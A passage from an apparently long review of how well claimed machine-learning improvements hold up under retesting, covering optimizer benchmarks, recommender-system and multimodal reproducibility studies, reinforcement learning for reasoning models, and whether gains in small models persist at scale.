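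These speedups are measured in tokens rather than hours. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a good implementation can keep the extra computation of matrix-based methods below 10% per step. Overhead of that size matters little for a 1.3x speedup, but it could cancel most of a 1.1x speedup.

The ranking also changed during training. As the learning rate fell, the loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once, and some early leaders ended up behind. The final ranking also depended on the length of the run. Muon was best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, did better at 160.

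### A similar benchmark with different winners

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) was a similar study from about the same time. The researchers trained about 2,900 models, the largest with 720 million parameters, and also found that training length affects the optimizers' ranking. In the shortest runs of one experiment, six methods beat AdamW, but AdamW narrowed the gap with SOAP and a version of Muon as training continued.

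But they found different winners. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS were far ahead of the other methods, including Muon. AdEMAMix adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS reduces the noise in the gradient. Wen and colleagues had found MARS slower than the matrix-based methods, but they had not tested AdEMAMix.

Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues mostly tuned with batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier, which favors methods that average out the noise. Developers of large models typically use batches of millions of tokens, so results from the larger batches are more relevant to them.

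Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens for their 720-million-parameter models. They trained these models with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, whereas Wen and colleagues had found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best for models of 520 million parameters. Semenov and colleagues' benchmark may therefore have missed the best settings for some methods, despite its thousands of runs.

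The two studies' results on SOAP are also hard to reconcile. Semenov and colleagues approximately recreated the SOAP paper's setup, but used stronger weight decay, let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, and removed an extra term from the loss. The SOAP paper had taken its values for these three settings from popular codebases. After the changes, AdamW beat SOAP. This suggests that SOAP's 1.4x speedup also depended partly on the settings, even though the SOAP paper used a tuned baseline.

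Results for Muon also depend on the version. The original applied no weight decay to the matrices it updates. Semenov and colleagues found that adding weight decay gave a large improvement at all three model sizes they tried, and that the original version did worse as models grew.

### Whether better scaling preserves the speedup

Qiu and colleagues argue that speedups shrink mainly because researchers choose poor hyperparameters for their larger models. Tuning a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually tune a small one and use a rule to adjust the values for the large one, but the correct rule differs between optimizers.

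Qiu and colleagues derived the rules by requiring each update to change a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. When the width doubles, the learning rate should halve for AdamW but stay the same for most of the matrices that Muon updates. They also found in experiments that weight decay should halve when the width doubles, for every optimizer they tested.

One team tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters, then used rules to scale the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4x throughout. When the team instead kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the speedup quickly disappeared as models grew. When they scaled Muon by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1x. To check the larger models' settings, the team doubled and halved them, and found no improvement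 for any optimizer, including AdamW.

So a poor scaling rule can make a speedup shrink, but it may not be why Wen and colleagues saw one shrink. They fitted separate curves for each optimizer rather than keeping the settings constant. A full sweep for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters showed that the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They report no such check for Muon, whose settings may have been worse. But by Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb, an error of 0.003 on a loss of about 3 corresponds to only about 2% in compute. Muon's settings would need to have been much further off to turn a speedup of 1.4 into 1.1.

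Batch size doesn't explain the disagreement either. Both teams expect matrix-based optimizers to do better with large batches, but Qiu and colleagues found the larger speedup with smaller batches, of about 120,000 tokens. Training both sets of models in one codebase, with each team's hyperparameters, would help find the cause.

Some of the researchers who had reported the shrinking speedup later proposed a remedy, Hyperball, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Because of normalisation, doubling every number in many of a model's weight matrices causes almost no change in its output, so training these matrices matters only through changes in their direction. Weight decay affects this indirectly by shrinking the matrix, because an update of a given size turns a small matrix further than a large one. Hyperball drops weight decay for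 these matrices and fixes the size of both the matrix and its updates, so the learning rate directly controls how far the matrix turns.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the paper's chart shows a speedup over AdamW of 20–30% for Muon with Hyperball and about 10% for Muon with weight decay. The paper's text instead describes the 20–30% as a gain over Muon with weight decay. If the chart is right, that gain is roughly 9–18%.

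A public contest to train a fixed model in as few steps as possible provides weaker evidence that Hyperball improves on weight decay. Muon needed 3,325 steps with either one, and its final loss was only 0.0008 lower with Hyperball.

Wen, Dang and colleagues also trained models of eight billion parameters, much larger than those in the retests, on 159 billion tokens. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This is encouraging because the earlier study had predicted that ordinary Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at seven billion parameters. But the researchers chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand. In the earlier study, two changes to AdamW's settings lowered a small model's loss by 0.035, so better tuning of AdamW might remove most of the gap, although better tuning of Muon might also widen it.

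### A Muon improvement that mostly disappeared

Muon has become a baseline for newer methods, and the same problem can arise when it is poorly tuned. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared Muon-SW, a variant in which weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls, with Muon using constant weight decay, so the results don't measure Muon's advantage over AdamW.

With the same hyperparameters for both methods, Muon-SW's loss was 0.035 bits per byte lower than the baseline's, equivalent to a speedup of 1.52. When Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, the gap fell to 0.0026 and the speedup to 1.03. The shared weight decay was too strong for both methods, but it did less harm to Muon-SW, which applies about a quarter less decay over a run.

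The small remaining gain is probably real at this size, since Muon-SW did better with all four seeds. Xin also compared three model sizes, tuning only the weight decay. The models are mixtures of experts, and the table gives the number of parameters active for each token.

| Active parameters | Gap with shared settings | Gap after tuning | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
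| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The surviving share doubled partly because the gap with shared settings shrank. If that gap had stayed at 0.035, the share at the largest size would have been about 15%. The tuned gap grew by about 40%, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon's gain over AdamW shrank. But the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting, and some of the best settings appeared to lie outside the range that Xin searched. Models this small are also a poor guide to models with billions of parameters.

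Another of Xin's results supports the argument about scaling rules. Predicting the largest model's weight decay from those of the two smaller models raised the loss by 0.0014 for the baseline and 0.0020 for Muon-SW. These increases are a substantial fraction of the 0.0051 gap that the experiment was meant to measure.

### Large models trained with Muon

Some developers have adopted Muon while this dispute continues. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a variant called MuonClip, and Wen and colleagues name the model as a notable exception to the general preference for AdamW. Xin reports that Microsoft trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 with Muon for most of its matrices and AdamW for the rest.

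These models are evidence that Muon can work at very large sizes, but not of how large its speedup is. Measuring the speedup would require training a comparable model with a well-tuned AdamW, which would cost a similar amount. Developers could have good reasons to choose Muon even if the speedup is small. A speedup of 1.1 would save about 9% of the training tokens, and Qiu and colleagues found Muon the easiest to tune of the matrix-based optimizers they tested.

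## How do claims fare in other branches of machine learning?

Retests outside language-model pretraining have given similar results. In recommendation systems, in models that combine several kinds of data, and in training language models to reason, most retested methods failed to beat a well-tuned older method, though a few did.

### Recommendation systems

A recommendation system uses a person's past choices to predict which films, songs or articles they will choose next. CMN, the method that lost to a list of popular items, was one of 18 that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues set out to check. They selected every long paper at four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 that used deep learning to produce a ranked list of recommendations. A fixed rule like this stops a retesting team from picking papers that look weak. After asking the original authors for missing code or data and waiting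 30 days, the team could reproduce 7 of the 18.

Most of the simple methods in the comparison are nearest-neighbor methods. One version treats two items as similar if the same people chose both, then recommends the items most similar to those the user already has. The team tuned the simple methods but kept the published settings for nearly all the new methods. This is reasonable because the original authors had chosen those settings for the same datasets.

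| New method | Result against the simple methods |
|---|---|
| CMN | Lost on all three datasets |
| MCRec | Lost on every measure, on the one dataset tested |
| CDL | Lost for lists of 50 items, won some comparisons for longer lists |
| CVAE | Lost for lists of 50 items, won some comparisons for longer lists |
| NeuMF | Lost on one dataset; won on the other, but lost there to an older linear method |
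| SpectralCF | Lost on all three datasets after a correction to the test data |
| Mult-VAE | Won by 10–20% |

On the data its authors had shared, SpectralCF's top 20 recommendations included 50% more of the right items than the best simple method's did. The paper described a random division into training and test data, but popular items made up far more of the test data than a random division would produce. When the retesting team made its own random divisions, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the right items, compared with 29.1% for the best simple method and 18.5% for the list of popular items. SpectralCF's authors did not explain the discrepancy when the team contacted them.

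The published code for MCRec and NeuMF had a different flaw. It stopped training based on scores on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is.

The finding that six of the seven new methods lost to simple ones slightly overstates the problem. Each new method was compared with several simple ones, so it had several chances to lose, and some margins were small. On one measure, NeuMF scored 70.2% on the Pinterest dataset and the best simple method scored 71.1%. The methods in the 11 papers that the team could not reproduce might also have done better or worse than the seven it could. But a larger follow-up covering the same years, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found much the same, with simple methods able to outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

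### Gains that do not add up

The recommender systems CDL and CVAE show how a field can report steady gains without making progress. CDL appeared in 2015, and the CVAE paper used it as a baseline three years later. On the CiteULike-a dataset, CDL's top 50 recommendations included 5.4% of the right items and CVAE's included 7.7%, an improvement of about 40%. But a nearest-neighbor method that uses both past choices and item descriptions found 18.4%.

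A reader of ten abstracts that each report a 5% improvement can't tell from them how much the field has advanced. If each paper improved on the previous best method, the last method would be 63% better than the first baseline. If all ten instead beat the same weak baseline, the field would have advanced by 5% at most, and not at all if a well-tuned older method was already that good.

The problem is older than deep learning. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of search engines by Armstrong and colleagues, who concluded that researchers had published many papers but that the reported improvements "don't add up". They also cite a later analysis in which neither of two neural search methods significantly outperformed carefully tuned baselines. Weak baselines can also spread from one paper to the next. Several later recommendation papers used NeuMF as a leading method to beat,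 so their comparisons may have been weak as well.

### Models that combine several kinds of data

Researchers have proposed many neural networks for combining different kinds of data, called modalities. A hospital might use one to predict a patient's outcome from an X-ray, blood tests and a heart trace. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, rebuilt 19 of these methods and tested them on nine datasets with 2 to 23 modalities. They chose mostly recent methods from leading venues that made an explicit change to a standard design, and preferred those with enough published detail to rebuild faithfully.

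The researchers' baseline processes each modality with its own network and feeds the results into an ordinary transformer. They trained every method on five different splits of each dataset, then estimated the probability that it beat the baseline by more than 1%. The highest probability for any method was about 30%, and that method had a roughly 70% probability of a practical tie. Three methods were almost certainly worse than the baseline. The new methods did not reliably beat even a model that used only the most informative modality.

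Rheude and colleagues found that none of the original papers they surveyed included hyperparameter tuning or a statistical significance test in its evaluation, and only 21% gave error bars.

The retest may have favored its own baseline. The team first searched a wide range of settings for the baseline, then used the best ones as the starting point for tuning the new methods. It tuned one new method from scratch as a check and found no material change, but did not check the other 18. Some methods also failed under conditions far from those they were designed for. One design needs a separate transformer for every ordered pair of modalities, so 3 modalities need 6 transformers and 23 need 506. Its failure with 23 modalities shows that it does not transfer to that setting, but is not evidence against the original claim.

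### How reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason

After a language model is pretrained on ordinary text, developers improve its reasoning in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked solutions, often from a larger model, in which case researchers call the result a distilled model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions to problems with known answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

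The most popular reinforcement learning method for this purpose is GRPO. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. Each right attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right attempt a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. Training then makes every token in a right attempt more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely, in proportion to these weights.

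Many papers propose small changes to this recipe. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, so the weights become 0.75 and −0.25.

### Published reasoning models, scored again

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored published reasoning models with the same software on the same type of hardware. They did not repeat the training, so they tested only whether each finished model was as good as its developers had claimed.

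The most common test, AIME'24, has only 30 competition problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model's score changes from one run to the next. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Changing the hardware alone shifted a model's score by up to 8 points.

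The table shows average scores for R1-Distill and for seven models that other teams made from it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (start) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 | 53.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 | 53.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 | 51.8 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 54.9 |
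| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 | 55.5 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They concluded that only DeepScaleR was robustly better than R1-Distill. In their view, II-Thought and FastCuRL had overfitted, meaning they did better on the familiar 2024 problems but not significantly so on the newer 2025 ones.

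That verdict looks too harsh for FastCuRL. The average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. FastCuRL averaged 4.7 points more than R1-Distill on AIME'25, and the published spreads imply a standard error of about 2 points for that difference. FastCuRL also had the highest score on OlympiadBench. But ten runs on the same 30 problems cannot show how a model would do on 30 different ones, or whether a second training run with the same method would do as well.

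### Starting scores that were too low

A paper can also exaggerate its gain by reporting too low a score for the model before training. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, this starting score was well below the one in the model's official release or in standardized tests such as those by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several, the trained model scored below the correct starting score.

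*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported that rewarding the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, whether or not its answers were right, raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 28.8. The paper gave the model's starting score as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. From that higher starting score, random rewards would have added about 6 points and correct ones about 14.

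Chandak and colleagues suggest that some of this training mainly taught the model to give its answers in the format the test required. Better prompts or a higher limit on answer length can achieve the same thing without training.

They compared published numbers and did not score the models from before and after training in the same way. A better test might have raised the final scores as well as the starting ones, leaving the gain intact. So the comparison shows that the claimed gains are unreliable, but not how large the real ones are.

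A later comparison of algorithms has the same problem. Zhou, in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning*, applied 14 variants of reinforcement learning to R1-Distill and reported large gains from all of them. But Zhou's starting score on AIME'24 was 19.6%, about 9 points below Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure for the same model. After training, the 14 models scored between 24.7% and 30.8%, close to what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured without further training. Zhou limited answers to about 8,000 tokens during training, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,000. If Zhou's tests also had the 8,000-token limit, the training may partly have taught the model to finish its answers within that limit.

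### A software bug in a shared baseline

Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Several papers proposed mixing the two and reported better results. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that the apparent advantage came largely from faulty baselines.

The main bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used software library. When a batch is too large for a chip's memory, DeepSpeed splits it into pieces and adds up their gradients before the optimizer updates the parameters. From September 2024, one DeepSpeed configuration passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer. With eight pieces, the model would have learned from an eighth of its data. A second bug, in another library, OpenRLHF, gave short and long pieces equal weight when averaging the loss.

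Both bugs weakened the supervised baseline. The DeepSpeed bug did not affect the mixed methods because their developers had built them with other software. Fixing both bugs raised the baseline's average score over six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, and a separate implementation scored 53.8, so the correction is convincing. The baseline for SRFT, one of the mixed methods, was weak for another reason. Its learning rate was a tenth of that used in the other papers.

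With a sound first stage, the usual two-stage procedure averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests. The best of five mixed methods, SRFT, had a published average of 53.2, though it did better on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five methods, once each, and took the other three methods' scores from the original papers. Both retrained methods scored below their published figures, which were themselves several points below 57.0.

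Limozin and colleagues name seven papers that used the same setup for their supervised baseline. A single weak baseline can undermine a whole group of papers, so these seven failures are not independent. If the original baseline had been sound, most of the claims might have passed.

### How much the algorithms differ

Comparisons in a single codebase suggest that most variants of these training algorithms perform about equally well. Zhou's starting scores are doubtful, but all 14 algorithms ran under the same conditions, so comparing them with one another is more informative. Their averages over six tests ranged from 45.7 to 48.9. PPO, which dates from 2017, scored 47.9, 1.0 point below the best. Zhou reports only one score for each algorithm, so the order could easily change in a second run.

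*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) covers about 240 training runs with eight algorithms, and includes 20 variants of DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Changing the loss formula altered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while changing the general type of training altered it by about 10 points and changing model size by about 50. The paper compares its result to a 2018 retest of GANs (a type of image generator) by Lucic and colleagues, in which variations in the loss formula also made little difference.

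Some parts of these algorithms do matter, though how much depends on the model. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) tested a version of GRPO in which models learned only from their better-than-average answers. This change lowered the average mathematics score of a model with half a billion parameters from 25.6 to 17.0, but lowered the scores of two larger models by only 1.6 and 0.3 points.

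Researchers can detect a difference of one or two points only if the noise is low enough, and noise varies greatly between setups. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. With that much noise, a researcher would need 16 runs of each method to detect a gain of 5 points reliably, and about 99 to detect a gain of 2. But in Limozin and colleagues' experiments, the average over six tests had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across three complete training runs, probably in large part because they averaged over many test problems and several answers to each. Even if the true noise is higher than estimated from three runs, a gap of 3.8 points in their setup is very unlikely to be luck.

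### Claims that held up

Reinforcement learning did clearly improve models that had not yet been trained to reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500 and from 29.0% to 43.8% on OlympiadBench, though the model's score on AIME'25 hardly changed. Another model, Open Reasoner Zero, scored higher on five of six tests than the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions.

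Supervised fine-tuning held up even better. OpenThinker, fine-tuned from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, scored 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 7.3% for the original model. Part of the gain was ability copied from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model whose solutions were used as training data. A developer whose model is already the strongest available cannot improve it this way.

Later work also casts doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning has little to offer distilled models. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained R1-Distill for 4,000 steps with a plain recipe and fixed hyperparameters, and the model's score on AIME'24 rose from 28% to 58%. The starting score matches Hochlehnert and colleagues' 28.7%, so an understated baseline cannot explain the gain. The training used half the compute of more elaborate methods, and the paper found that adding some popular refinements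 may make the results worse. These are the developers' own figures, but a gain of 30 points is far larger than the noise in any of these studies. If the gain is real, the earlier failures were due to particular recipes, and perhaps to too little training.

Most of these successes were large effects from an established type of training, run for a long time or on good data. Small changes to an algorithm's formula fared much worse.

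Mult-VAE, the recommendation method that beat all the simple ones, was a new formula, but the paper that introduced it compared it with strong older methods, including a linear one from 2011, and claimed an improvement of only about 3%. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the linear method themselves, Mult-VAE still beat it by up to 5% on the original measures, but the two were about equal on a measure that gives more credit for putting the right items near the top. SOAP is a similar case among optimizers, because its inventors had also tuned their baseline.

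## Do gains found in small models survive in larger ones?

Most retests so far used models of at most a few billion parameters, and many used far smaller ones. Developers of leading models train systems with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. They can't afford to try every change at that size, so they have to test changes on small models and hope the results carry over.

The option that does better in small tests is also the better one at larger scale much more often than chance would predict. But the ranking of methods can change as models grow, so a developer who relies on small tests will adopt some changes that later fail and reject others that would have helped.

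### How the curves of two methods can cross

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The usual version adds a fixed floor to two terms, one that shrinks as parameters increase and one that shrinks as tokens increase. If a developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and tokens, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

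On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, two methods with the same exponent have parallel lines, so the better one keeps the same speedup at every size. If the exponents differ, the lines cross somewhere. Let *s* be the compute of a run relative to a small test. Suppose the baseline's reducible loss is s^−0.10 and the new method's is 0.97 × s^−0.09. The new method's reducible loss is 3% lower in the small test but falls more slowly as compute grows.

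| Compute (*s*) | Baseline | New method | New method's loss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 3.0% lower |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.7% lower |
| 21 | 0.738 | 0.738 | the same |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.641 | 1.6% higher |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.521 | 3.9% higher |

The curves cross where s^0.01 = 1/0.97, at *s* of about 21. In the small test, the baseline would need 1.36 times as much compute to match the new method, so a reported speedup of 1.36 would be accurate. At *s* = 1,000, the baseline needs only 68% of the new method's compute. The small test contained no mistake, and tuning the baseline better would not have exposed the problem.

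### Ten kinds of architecture at up to five sizes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues looked for such crossings in real models. They trained ten kinds of architecture, at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, in the T5 codebase that Narang and colleagues had used for their 2021 retest. For five of these architectures, the table gives the loss at each size minus the standard transformer's, so negative numbers are better.

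| Architecture | 16 million | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million | 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeGLU | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Evolved Transformer | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Lightweight convolution | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| Performer | +0.41 | +0.42 | +0.48 | +0.55 | Not reported |

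The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, started slightly ahead and fell behind as the models grew. On SuperGLUE, it also led at the two smallest sizes, by 0.2 and 0.9 points, and trailed by 1.2 to 3.5 points at the other three. On GLUE, another set of language tasks, it led only at the smallest size, by 0.3 points, and on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, it never led.

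Lightweight convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbors instead of using attention, shows a larger change. It was 0.03 behind at the smallest size, close enough for a researcher to call it a substitute for attention that needs less compute, but 0.26 behind at the largest. Performer, which approximates attention to save compute on long texts, was already far behind at the smallest size, so a researcher could have seen from a small test that it was worse.

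GeGLU, one of the six winners in the 2021 retest, had no lead left over the transformer at 2.9 billion parameters. Part of its early lead may have come from size, since the smallest GeGLU model had 26 million parameters and the smallest transformer had 16 million. The largest GeGLU model still scored 1.4 points higher than the transformer on SuperGLUE, despite having the same loss. Tay and colleagues' table has only one result per model, so a lucky or unlucky run could explain that gap.

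Tay and colleagues concluded that the standard transformer improves fastest with compute, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. Their single training recipe closely followed T5's, so it probably suited the transformer best. They also warn readers not to trust the result for their largest Switch Transformer, because they scaled it badly. It had a higher loss than a model with about an eighth of its parameters.

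### How often small runs pick the better training data

A developer who chooses between two options with small runs usually trains only the winner at full size, so never learns whether the other would have been better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on all 25 of the text collections they compared, at 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion parameters. The collections differed in their sources and in how strictly poor web pages had been filtered out. They used three seeds for each combination of collection and size, which made 1,050 models.

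The team compared the 25 collections in all 300 possible pairs, using average accuracy on ten question-answering tasks. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that did better in models of 150 million parameters also did better at one billion. Each of the smaller models took roughly 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter model.

An accuracy of 80% is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it still means choosing the worse option one time in five. These mistakes probably matter less than that rate suggests, because pairs with similar results are the easiest to get wrong. Some may not be mistakes at all. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores between seeds was as much as two percentage points, so even averaging three runs can put the worse option ahead.

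Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several model sizes, and none gave better decisions than a ranking at one size for the same compute. Fitting could help when curves cross, but perhaps few of these did, or perhaps the fitting added more error than it removed.

The choice of measure made a large difference. A small model may get nearly every hard question wrong and still give the right answer a slightly higher probability after training on better data. The team could predict the winner in over 80% of pairs on several well-known tests by measuring that probability instead of accuracy, using 0.01% of the compute of the large runs. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, small models remained almost useless for predicting the winner.

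These results concern training data for models with one architecture. The success rate for new architectures or optimizers could differ, and one billion parameters is still small.

### Forecasting a task score is harder than picking a winner

A developer choosing between two options needs to know only which is better, but deciding whether a large run is worth its cost also requires predicting its score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often such predictions are possible. It re-examined results from an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how scores changed as the models' loss fell.

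Scores improved smoothly on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to forecast.

Even the choice of validation text can reverse a conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset appeared to improve faster on a conversational test than models trained on C4, but C4 appeared better when they measured the same models' loss on computer code.

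The 39% comes from one set of models, so it is not a general rate. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where three had visibly different trends. One of those three looked trendless there only because that study's models covered a narrow range of losses. The researchers add that better measurement might make more tasks predictable.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax has given an unusually frank account of a change that passed small tests but disappointed later. In full attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Other designs reduce the computation by comparing each token only with recent ones (sliding-window attention) or by replacing the comparisons with a running summary (linear attention).

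MiniMax mixed linear and full attention in an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01. According to Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, small versions of the mixture matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale the model had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. MiniMax then built a small-scale test for this weakness and adjusted the design until it seemed to match full attention. But the company had not checked whether the new test would predict results at still larger sizes, and it went back to full attention for a later model, M2.

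Sliding-window attention also failed when MiniMax tried to convert a partly trained model to it. The results got worse as texts got longer. In one test on texts of 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the sliding-window version scored 72, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

Sun gives no scores for the reasoning weakness, and the standard tests may have been unable to reveal it at any model size. Full attention also had practical advantages because its software was more mature. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), a blog post by a researcher who works on mixed designs, disputes the popular reading that MiniMax had shown efficient attention to be a dead end.

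The failure at scale concerned particular designs, and MiniMax did not give up on the broader idea. VentureBeat reported that its next series, M3, would use a new form of sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only a selection of the others. According to a blog post by the company Kili Technology, this cut the compute for attention by a factor of 28 on texts of a million tokens.

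### Reinforcement learning choices that start slowly

Rankings can also change during a single training run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one AI chip) to study reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of their experiments used the same eight-billion-parameter model, so "small-scale" here refers to short training runs rather than small models.

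They described the share of problems that a model solves after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved before training, A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute, M is the compute at which it has made half its gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods start at 0.30 with B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61 but takes 2,500 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 0.43 to 0.34. After 10,000, the second leads by 0.59 to 0.55.

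In two real cases, the option that did better early in training ended up worse. Small batches of problems gave better results at first, but larger batches overtook them. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A team that compared these options in short runs would have picked the worse one both times.

Several popular refinements mainly changed the speed of learning, not the ceiling. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, made little difference to either. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team added it to a basic recipe, but removing it from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, hardly mattered for the same model. A gain can therefore depend on which other changes a developer has already adopted.

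Khatri and colleagues argue that fitting the curve early can show which method will perform best. In their largest test, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the forecast closely matched the result at 100,000. That is impressive for a run this long, but the forecast covered only a doubling of GPU-hours. They usually had to exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get a stable fit, so very short runs would not be enough. Three repeated runs also gave ceilings that differed by about 0.02, which makes smaller differences hard to interpret.

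### Improvements that small tests miss

If the labels in the invented example are swapped, the small test leads to the opposite mistake. The method that works better in large models now loses every comparison below *s* = 21, so a developer who stops there will discard it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the most valuable changes to language models have been those whose gains grow with compute. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When they tested important changes in small models, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested still left the total below 100.

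They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Reducible loss fell as compute^−0.093 for the transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Without four improvements made since 2017, the transformer had nearly the same exponent, −0.089.

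Extending these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360.

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |

The first two sources grow with compute, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

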